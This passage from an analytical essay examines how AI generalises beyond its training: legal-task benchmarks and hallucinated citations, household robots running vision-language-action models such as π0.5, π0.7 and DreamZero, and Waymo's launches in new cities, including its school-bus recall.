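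If errors were independent, a model would need to meet 98.9% of criteria to complete half the tasks ($0.5^{1/62}$). If errors remained as clustered as they were for Opus 5, about 98.1% would be enough, which still means cutting missed criteria by about two thirds, from 5.9% to 1.9%. At this level, small improvements in the share of criteria met have large effects on the all-pass rate. On the Vals AI version, GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of criteria and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3%, but Gemini's all-pass rate was two thirds higher.

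Grading errors matter too. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that the work met, perfect work with 62 criteria would fail 46% of the time. Vals AI notes that no answer could satisfy 17 criteria in the 120 private tasks, so Harvey removed them. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass before then. Faults like these make the scores too low, but they can't explain why most of the remaining tasks failed.

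### Questions with no file attached

LAB provides the documents, but a lawyer doing research has to find the law, check that it is still in force and decide what to do when sources disagree. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills with 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practising attorneys, averaging fifteen years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. The agents could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion in its rubric and every web address it cited led to the authority it named.

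Claude Opus 4.8, the best of thirteen models, was fully correct on 42.9% of questions and scored 85.4% with partial credit. The missing parts were often important. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed because of a bad citation.

Drozdov and colleagues also gave the models the questions without any tools, which comes close to measuring what they had learned in training. Opus 4.8 still earned 63.0% of the available marks, but its answers were fully correct on only 8.7% of questions. A search tool made up at least part of the shortfall, without any experience of legal practice. Human lawyers look up the law too, so needing to do so is hardly a weakness specific to models.

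Searching more did not help by itself. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns per question and answered 15.5% of the questions fully correctly, while Opus 4.8 took about twelve turns per question. The stronger agents spent their effort reading and checking authorities instead of searching repeatedly.

Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict, even though the rubrics for these questions were slightly shorter. The average all-pass rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the rest. Finding a statute and a court decision is partly a matter of search, but deciding which one governs a new set of facts takes legal judgement, which lawyers develop largely through practice. Results also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law.

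Newer models score higher. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a leaderboard updated in November, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 55.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 55.3%. Those percentages correspond to 116 and 115 of the 208 questions in the test set, so they are not strictly comparable with the 42.9% on all 413 questions.

### Whether all-pass grading is too harsh

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass grading by pointing out that a report finding eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since either of the missing two could change the price of a deal. But few associates hand in perfect drafts, and partners expect to correct them without considering the work worthless. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly argues that AI models are already very useful when an experienced lawyer supervises them.

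The same article describes a trial by Legora, another legal AI company. Legora planted four errors in a set of draft accounts and had an agent running GPT-6 Astra check every figure against 41 documents. Within minutes, the agent finished and found all four errors, including a gap of £500,000. It also recorded each check for a lawyer to review. The trial is a good example of useful work under supervision, but it involved matching numbers more than interpreting legal text, and Legora was testing its own product.

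An all-pass rate of 20% is also hard to interpret without human scores, because experienced lawyers might fail many of these rubrics too. In the *Legal Research Bench* study, attorneys grading the same answers agreed on only 83.4% of individual criteria. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that did include lawyers. Three specialized legal research products and ChatGPT all beat lawyers who used traditional methods, and the four AI products scored within four points of one another. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that some major vendors did not take part and at least one withheld its results, which weakens the comparison among products more than the comparison with lawyers. ChatGPT's result suggests that a general model with web access needed little legal specialization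 to answer questions of this kind.

Controlled trials of people using AI are more relevant to the objection. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) by Schwarcz and colleagues, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Both improved the quality of students' work and their productivity. On the tasks where o1-preview made a significant difference, productivity rose by 34% to 140%. Neither tool would have come near a perfect score on LAB, so a model can be worth using even if it can't finish the job by itself.

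These trials do not show how well supervision works in a firm. The participants were students doing set tasks, whereas a partner reviews drafts between other jobs and signs the result. Students using o1-preview also introduced some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI introduced about as many as students without AI.

Some errors are easier for a reviewer to catch than others. If a memo gives the wrong date for a contract, she can check it against the contract. If the memo omits a clause, she may have to read the contracts herself to notice, which could take most of the time the model saved. All-pass grading seems about right when a memo misses a risk, though it may be harsh when only a date is missing.

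The original grading was too lenient in one respect. Its rubric listed what a good memo should contain, so a memo could meet every criterion and still include something false. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a major influence on which work they preferred, so Artificial Analysis added its hallucination check. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria on that version, the most of the top fifteen models, but its all-pass rate was only 8.9% and it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task.

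Invented citations are the best-known kind of hallucination in law. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Specialized tools reduced the problem, but commercial legal research products still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and has kept growing.

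The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Many of the cases also involve people representing themselves, who have no senior colleague to check their work. Still, a made-up case is among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look it up in a few minutes. Some lawyers have skipped even that check, so it is risky to assume a supervisor will spend hours reading eight contracts to find the clause a draft left out.

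## Robots in unfamiliar homes and tasks

Language models learn mainly from text, and legal work mostly produces text, but housework has physical results, such as a folded shirt or a clean counter. The web has plenty of instructions for folding a shirt, but they rarely record how far to turn the wrist or how hard to grip the cloth. If Reed is right that describing a task is very different from doing it, the difference should matter especially for robots.

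A robot can face at least four kinds of novelty, and success with one does not guarantee success with another. The object or the wording of the request may be new. The room may be new, with drawers in unexpected places. The task may need a movement the robot has never made, such as untying a shoelace. The robot itself may be new, with longer arms or a different gripper, so that movements learned on another machine no longer work.

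### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the robots described here run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually build one as follows:

1. They start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. It can already recognize a mug or a drawer.
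2. They train it on demonstrations. Typically, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the positions of the joints. The model learns to predict what the person made the robot do next.
3. They add a smaller network, called an action expert, which produces smooth movements fast enough to control a robot.

One such model is π0.7, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that the model's vision-language part has 4 billion parameters and its action expert has 860 million. The action expert plans 50 small movements at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer plan, so it can correct its course two or three times a second.

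A long chore also needs a plan. In the company's earlier π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe, the same model first writes the next step in words and then chooses movements for that step:

$$\pi(a, s \mid o, c) = \pi(a \mid o, s)\,\pi(s \mid o, c)$$

Here $c$ is the command, such as "clean the kitchen", $o$ is what the robot currently observes, $s$ is the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and $a$ is the movement. The choice of movement depends on the step but not on the command, so developers can use different data to improve how the model chooses steps and how it chooses movements. Web text and spoken coaching can teach the model which step comes next, and recordings from quite different robots can teach it how to pick up a plate.

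### Homes outside the training data

Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training. The rest came from other robots, many of them arms fixed to a table, and from the web.

Black and colleagues then took robots into three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The robots succeeded consistently on these chores, which took two to five minutes, and could also spend 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a kitchen or bedroom after a single instruction. But the scores are averages over ten trials, which is too few to establish reliability. Even a robot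 with ten perfect trials could still fail about a quarter of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A more informative experiment tested whether a robot has to learn each home separately. The researchers trained models on housework from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They trained each model on the same number of distinct examples, so only the variety of the data differed. They then tested these models on making a bed and the three other chores, in mock homes that were new to all of them. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well on average as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes.

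This result bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that the loop of use and improvement may have to repeat at each new site. For these chores, experience in about a hundred other homes helped as much as experience in the home where the robot would work. But people still had to take robots into those homes and steer them through the housework. The result supports the claim that field experience can come from other sites, but it doesn't show that such experience is unnecessary.

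A model trained only on recordings from the test homes, without the data from other robots or the web, did significantly worse than the broadly trained model, which had no data from those homes. A model trained only on data from the 104 locations also did badly.

Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to how well the model did chores in the mock homes, but it made the model much worse at picking up kinds of objects that were not in the robot recordings. Leaving out the data from other robots hurt performance on both tests. The model seems to have learned mainly what people's words mean from the web data, and how to move from the robot data.

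General knowledge was not enough even for planning. In one test, the researchers had GPT-4 choose each step in place of π0.5, using a description of the task and a list of common steps. GPT-4 was the worst of the planners they tried, and a human expert did better but not as well as π0.5. GPT-4 presumably knew that dirty plates go in the sink, but it had no training on what this robot could see and do. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might plan much better.

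The remaining failures look like gaps in skill. The robots had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Sometimes an arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, or a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

### Tasks nobody had demonstrated

π0.5 did familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms. With π0.7, released in April 2026, Physical Intelligence went further and asked for tasks it had not deliberately collected any demonstrations of.

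The developers mainly changed how they labelled the training data. A model that imitates every recording will imitate the clumsy ones too, so developers often throw these away. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each one with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. In use, the operator asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. To test this on laundry, they trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of recordings, and on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as the developers added worse recordings, while models trained without the labels could get worse. The developers also used a separate image generator to give π0.7 a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

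Without any demonstrations of these tasks, π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones. However, its success rates were between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of a task and a robot, compared with often above 90% on tasks in its training data. Its failure rate was therefore at least two to four times as high in the new cases. The results are impressive as research, but a robot that fails this often is of little use in a kitchen.

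The best comparison with people involved folding shirts. The company had collected its laundry data mostly on small, light robots. It then tested shirt folding on a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had recordings of other tasks but none of laundry. Ten of its most experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours, also tried to fold shirts with these arms for the first time.

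| First attempts at folding a shirt with the heavy arms | Average share of the task completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

Rather than copy the technique operators usually used on the small robots, which was to tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. This is strong evidence that skill can carry over from one body to another. But the comparison with operators covers only first attempts. The operators would presumably have improved with each shirt, whereas π0.7 would need further training to improve, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare after a week.

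Longer tasks usually needed help. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, describes a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did part of the job but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers then trained the planning part of the model on the instructions from several coached attempts. Across five tasks, the robot then did roughly as well alone as it had with a live coach. It still needed some experience of the task, but a person could supply this by talking, without steering the arms.

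It is hard to tell how new these tasks were. After a lot of searching, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't definitively sort tasks into seen and unseen, and that the model may be recombining skills it learned elsewhere. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since the user doesn't have to collect new data either way. That seems right for someone who wants an air fryer loaded, but the distinction matters more for predicting what a robot will do with a machine that resembles nothing in its training data.

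Task variety again mattered. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks made π0.7 substantially worse at new tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm.

### New meanings and new movements

A VLA gets its general knowledge from still images and text. Ye, Ge and colleagues argued in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (February 2026) that this is why such models handle new concepts better than new movements. An earlier VLA could move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift because it had learned who she is from the web and how to move a can from robot data. But if the robot data contain no examples of untying a shoelace, knowing what a shoelace is doesn't help the model much.

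DreamZero instead starts from a model trained to generate video. Video shows how cloth folds and liquids pour, so it records a task more closely than a written description does. DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the movements that would produce it. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones, which stops errors in the video from building up.

The researchers, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, collected about 500 hours of recordings with a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. They trained DreamZero and two existing VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on these recordings. All the tests with the two-armed robot used new places and new objects. They also ran a version of the test on a single-armed robot, using a public dataset.

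| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, two arms (share completed) | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| New tasks, two arms (share completed) | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| New tasks, one arm (share completed) | 49% | 33% |
| New tasks, one arm (finished outright) | 22.5% | 12.5% |

These are large gains, and the VLAs had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of robot data. Versions without it scored close to zero. Some of the credit the VLAs received was also somewhat generous, since they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

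DreamZero still failed most of the time. On the single-armed robot, it finished 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with 5 for GR00T and 3 for π0.5. The training data may also have favoured it. Ye and colleagues collected varied recordings with little repetition because they expected their design to learn well from them, whereas developers of VLAs have usually relied on many demonstrations of the same task.

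A further experiment suggests that the advantage depends on how much data a task has. The researchers trained the models on three tasks and tested them in new surroundings. DreamZero did clearly better at packing fruit, which had 12 hours of demonstrations. The best VLAs did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables, which had 33 and 40 hours. Three tasks can't establish a trend, but the results are consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' finding, for computer code, that pretraining helps less as domain data accumulate.

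DreamZero could also learn from watching video. After the researchers showed it 12 minutes of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no information about joints or motors, the average share of each task it completed rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from another robot, it rose to 55.4%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so part of the gain could be chance. If the gain holds up, video of people at work could replace much of the slow work of steering robots by hand.

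The researchers took the model trained on the first robot and gave it 55 recordings, about 30 minutes in total, from a different two-armed robot. It could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that were not in those recordings, including teddy bears and paper bags. Half an hour is very little compared with 500 hours, but the two robots have similar grippers, and picking things up is one of the easier tasks. A five-fingered robot hand would probably need much more data.

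Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong prediction in the video, which the robot then carried out accurately, so better video models should make it a better robot controller. DreamZero also has a memory of only about six seconds, struggles with tasks such as inserting a key, and needs two powerful data-centre chips to update its plan seven times a second.

### Small changes and repeated runs

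Average scores can hide how easily a robot's performance breaks down. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the two best entries in a 2025 contest on simulated housework, RLC and Comet, which both build on π0.5. The contest has 50 tasks, such as preparing a lunch box or cooking bacon, and ten versions of each with the robot and the objects in different starting positions.

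On 20 tasks of moderate difficulty, RLC met 25.6% of the goals on average and Comet met 19.2%. Many of these tasks are longer and harder than putting dishes in a sink, and a simulator's images differ from a real camera's, so the figures don't contradict π0.5's results in real homes. But they show that the same technology was far from handling ordinary housework in general.

The scores were also unstable. When the researchers reran the published RLC model with the official software and the same random seeds, its scores on three tasks, including storing food, differed from the posted ones by more than 27 points. They suspect that the simulator draws light and shadow slightly differently each time and that the model is sensitive to this. The differences were larger when the starting positions changed. In about half the tasks, the results clustered near complete success or complete failure, depending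 on how the scene was set up.

Eight robotics experts watched all 500 recordings to identify what went wrong. Failed grasps affected the most tasks. Often there was no good way to grip an object where it lay, such as a book flat on a table, and the robot did not slide it to the edge first. Robots also picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet where the objects were supposed to go. Some mixed up whole tasks, putting a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. A vision-language model could almost certainly identify a fridge as the wrong place for shoes, so these errors are a good example of knowledge that does not carry over to a robot's actions.

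The contest's scoring ignores damage, so a robot that drops a mixer and then puts it in the cabinet gets full marks. Rasouli and colleagues counted such mishaps and found at least one involving a target object in 17 of RLC's 20 tasks. When they removed credit for mishandled objects, RLC's average fell only from 25.6% to 23.9%. The small decrease isn't reassuring, mainly because the robot often failed to pick objects up, so it had fewer chances to drop them.

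They also cite earlier tests in which clutter, different lighting or a moved camera made robots much less successful. Those tests used fixed arms at a table, which should have been easier than working throughout a house.

*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler experiment that changes one thing at a time. In simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The researchers trained models on 100 pairs of demonstrations with the target turned 45 degrees to the left or right, then tested them at seven other angles. A person who could do the task at 45 degrees would have little trouble at 30. At the new angles, a version of π0.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time, and Cosmos Policy, which like DreamZero starts from a video model, succeeded 6.0% of the time.

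Such narrow training probably encouraged the models to memorize two routes. Without retraining them, the researchers let the models look up demonstrations at other angles, performed by a pusher of a different shape. Success rose to 25.1% for π0.5 and 34.9% for Cosmos Policy. On five new tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, the same approach raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 4.0% to 31.5%. But replaying the closest demonstration, with no learned model, achieved 26.0%, so most of the gain on those tasks came from having a record of the task, as Reed would predict.

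Unusual wording also causes trouble. When Ai and colleagues used ordinary phrases such as "pick up the spoon", π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well, but π0.7 did significantly better than the older models with requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". The older models also struggled with instructions that contradicted patterns in the training data, such as to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, and π0.7 did considerably better. Newer models therefore seem less sensitive to wording, though the developer ran these tests itself.

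### What practice adds

A robot that only imitates people can at best be as good as its demonstrations, and small errors can carry it into situations that no demonstration covers. Practice shows the robot its own mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a way for a VLA to learn from them. After general training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and further demonstrations of the task itself, the developers repeat three steps:

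1. The robot attempts the task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second model learns from all these attempts to estimate, at any moment, how long the robot still needs to finish.
3. The developers use these estimates to label each movement as better or worse than expected. The robot's model trains on all the movements, with their labels. In use, it produces movements of the better kind.

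The labels depend on a quantity called the advantage. In simplified form, if $T$ is the estimated time to completion and a movement takes $t$ seconds,

$$A = T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}} - t.$$

If the estimate is 60 seconds before a two-second movement and 50 seconds after it, the movement has saved eight seconds more than expected and gets a good label. If the robot drops the shirt instead and the estimate rises to 75 seconds, the advantage is −17 seconds and the movement gets a bad label. The robot can therefore learn from every part of an attempt, even though people judge only the final result.

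On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the increase probably came from working faster, since cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for instance, would raise successes by only an eighth at the same pace. The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging.

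These gains came from practice on the task itself, on top of an enormous amount of general training. This suggests that a pretrained robot can still improve after it is deployed. The practice also required people to judge the robot's attempts and step in when things went wrong.

However, not every robot has to repeat the practice, because a later model can learn from recordings of it. π0.7 matched the specially trained versions of π∗0.6 at making coffee, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at some of this work. It needed no special training because its general training included recordings of the specialised models practising. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without recordings of robots working on their own, it did significantly worse, especially in speed.

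Customers still seem to need to adapt models to their own work. On its website, Physical Intelligence quotes a customer whose robots pack orders. The customer found π0.6 faster and more reliable than π0.5, with both models fine-tuned for the job, but still employed a remote team to step in when the robots got stuck. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models on their own data. The company would have less reason to offer this if its models were ready for most jobs without fine-tuning.

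### A car factory and a simulated humanoid

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and reported a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz, in which a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success. This is far above the 60% to 80% that π0.7 achieved on new tasks, but a production line repeats much the same job all day, so the test is closer to the box-building robots than to a robot in a stranger's kitchen. The result would be a remarkable example of transfer if the robot had practiced with those parts for only an afternoon, but after months of demonstrations it would mainly show that practice works. If the 96% applies to each part, a line that handles 1,000 parts a day would still leave people 40 failures to sort out.

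In the same month, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Astra is a general language model rather than a VLA built around robot demonstrations, so its training was much less specific to robots than π0.7's. If it also had no practice at these ten tasks, its score is good evidence that broad training can produce useful robot behaviour by itself. How much of the score reflects skill at movement depends on what Astra controlled. It had to supply the physical skill if it set the joint angles itself, but if it only picked commands such as "walk to the table", other software handled balance and grip, and Astra had roughly the job that GPT-4 did so badly for π0.5.

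## Self-driving cars in new cities

When a self-driving car moves to another city, the car and its job stay the same and only the place changes. This makes driving a fairly clean test of how much local experience a system needs when it already works elsewhere. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has made this move many times. By September 2026 it had driverless taxis in 14 US cities, as Compton reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

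### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo follows much the same steps each time. Waymo (2023) describes the first two, and Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the third.

1. People drive a small fleet by hand, which gives the system its first data about the area. In Sacramento, Waymo (2026) started this step in February.
2. The cars drive themselves with a specialist on board, who reports anything unusual about the place. Meanwhile, engineers test the software in a virtual replica of the city.
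3. Waymo compares the results with a baseline that it already trusts and retrains the system if it finds a local weakness.
4. The specialist gets out. The first passengers are employees, followed by invited members of the public and eventually anyone with the app.

Only some of the work of launching in a new city teaches the driving system anything. Mapping does, in a sense. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed maps as one more input beside the sensors, a kind of memory that lets the computer concentrate on whatever is new, such as a detour. The driving model doesn't have to learn the lanes of Dallas, just as a chatbot doesn't have to learn a clinic's protocol that someone has pasted into its prompt. But someone has to supply the map for each new city and keep it current.

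The supervised driving and the virtual replica are mainly checks, and the system learns from them only when engineers retrain it on the findings. Driverless service is both a check and a source of training data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that after a model called the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better responses to the same events, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation before releasing it.

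Lessons from one city reach the others through these releases. For example, Waymo says rain testing in Miami made driverless rides possible in wet weather in California and Phoenix.

### From four years to about one

Waymo began testing in Phoenix, its first market, in 2016 and opened a driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. It has moved much faster in recent cities. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides by a Waymo engineer, lists Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando and San Diego among the places Waymo chose for test drives in 2025. That November, Waymo removed the driver in Miami and expected to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. Those four cities got their first public riders on February 24, 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio*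 (2026).

| City | Test drives | First public riders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Dallas | 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| San Antonio | 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| San Diego | 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |

The dates in the last column come from Waymo's list of cities, its August 2026 post on Dallas and its October 2026 post on San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo sometimes returns to cities where it has tested before, so it may have visited some of these before 2025.

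Some of the remaining delay has nothing to do with learning. In July 2026, Waymo was about to start driverless trips for employees in San Diego but still needed permission to carry the public (Waymo, 2026). California granted it in mid-August (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026), and public rides began less than three weeks later. In San Antonio, the long wait between first riders and general opening probably has more to do with the supply of cars and Waymo's caution than with local roads, since the cars were already carrying passengers without a driver.

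Calendar time is also a poor measure of experience, because ten cars in a year can cover the same distance as 120 cars in a month. Waymo's launch announcements don't give the number of local miles driven before each launch. Knowing that number, and whether Waymo had to retrain anything, would help settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about separate loops. Waymo writes that the local differences it has to train for are "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no count.

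Waymo's safety figures don't show how well its cars drive when they first enter a city. The company reports 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers in the cities it serves, but this average can easily hide a bad start in one of them. If a new city accounted for 0.5% of all miles and had ten times the usual rate of these collisions, the overall rate would rise by only 4.5%. Crash rates by city and by month since launch would be much more informative.

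### What pretraining contributes to driving

The Waymo Foundation Model, which underlies the company's driving software, has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to track objects on the road. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. A system that only looked for free space could drive past if the lane beside it were clear, but the vision-language model can signal that it would be better to turn around.

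Recognizing burning vehicles seems like a good use of broad pretraining, because they are so rare that even a large fleet would take a long time to learn about them from its own driving, while the web has plenty of material about fire. But Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space, so it uses them to inform the faster system instead of to steer. This division resembles the one in π0.5, which learned what words mean mainly from web data and how to move mainly from robot data.

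Simulation is a second substitute for local driving. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week on roads, and its software has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. The other vehicles in these simulations react to what the car does, unlike those in a replay of recorded traffic. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that older simulators are limited by the data a fleet has collected. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative simulator meant to go further by producing camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never encountered (Waymo, 2026).

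Waymo still holds that nothing replaces driverless miles, because a human on board may compensate for odd situations without realising it. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios notes that this standard favours the company with the most miles. That is a good reason for caution, but Waymo also has a strong incentive to replace expensive road miles with cheap simulated ones and evidently hasn't managed to. Its argument is about driverless miles in general, and a car in Dallas can benefit from miles driven in Phoenix, so it doesn't follow that each city needs many of its own.

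### Wayve's 500 hours

The British company Wayve reported in 2025 that a model trained mainly on British roads drove about as well in the United States as in Britain after training on roughly 500 hours of additional American data, which the company collected over eight weeks. Wayve also reported that about 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle greatly improved the model's driving in that vehicle.

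Wayve's move to America is a harder test than Waymo's move from Phoenix to Dallas, because the model has to drive on the other side of the road as well as learn new signs and junctions. Wayve uses a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. If Wayve's figure is right, 500 hours is a small addition to the model's earlier training.

But the figure comes from Wayve's own measure of performance, in tests with a person ready to take over. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 500 hours is 10,000 miles. Even if a car drove that far without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once every 3,300 miles. American drivers average roughly half a million miles between police-reported crashes. So the local data could be enough to adapt the model but far too little to show that it is safe without a driver.

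In an outside test, independent observers could choose the routes and count the interventions, first with no American data and then after each additional 100 hours of it. Without such a test, Wayve's result is hard to compare with Waymo's. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo is a competitor, though, and Axios treats it as an open question whether there is a faster approach.

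### Cars that passed stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop sign extended, and stay stopped until the signals are off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often failed to do this in Austin. The Austin school district wrote to the company that it had recorded 19 illegal passings from the start of the school year to November 20, or about 1.5 a week. In one case, a student was still in the road.

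In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traced a fault to a software release of August 20, which reached most of its fleet in mid-September. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on.

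Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo sent a fix to all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. Five of the district's first 19 cases came after Waymo gave assurances about its software in a letter of November 5, though some of those cars may not yet have had the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The total rose from 19 to 24 by mid-January, eight weeks after the letter of November 20. About three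 of those weeks were probably holidays, so the rate was around one case per school week, which is not much of an improvement.

At least one later case had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers do this often, and the district counts a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year. But nobody has published how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, so their rate can't be compared with human drivers'.

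In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If so, the cars have gone several months of school without a citation. But illegally passing a school bus doesn't always lead to a citation, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not.

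More pretraining would probably not have prevented the original fault. Any large language model can state the rule about school buses, and one part of the cars' software correctly decided to stop. The cars went wrong because another part overrode that decision. In January, the car's software also produced the right question.

Better simulation might have caught the fault. Since the previous release did not behave this way, Waymo could have run both releases through the same encounters with school buses and looked for differences. This would have worked only if the car classified itself as blocking the bus in some of the scenes, and engineers who didn't suspect the problem had little reason to build such scenes. They are hard to stage even for people who know what they are looking for, as the parking-lot test shows. Timing may also have contributed, because a release prepared over the summer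 would have encountered few school buses.

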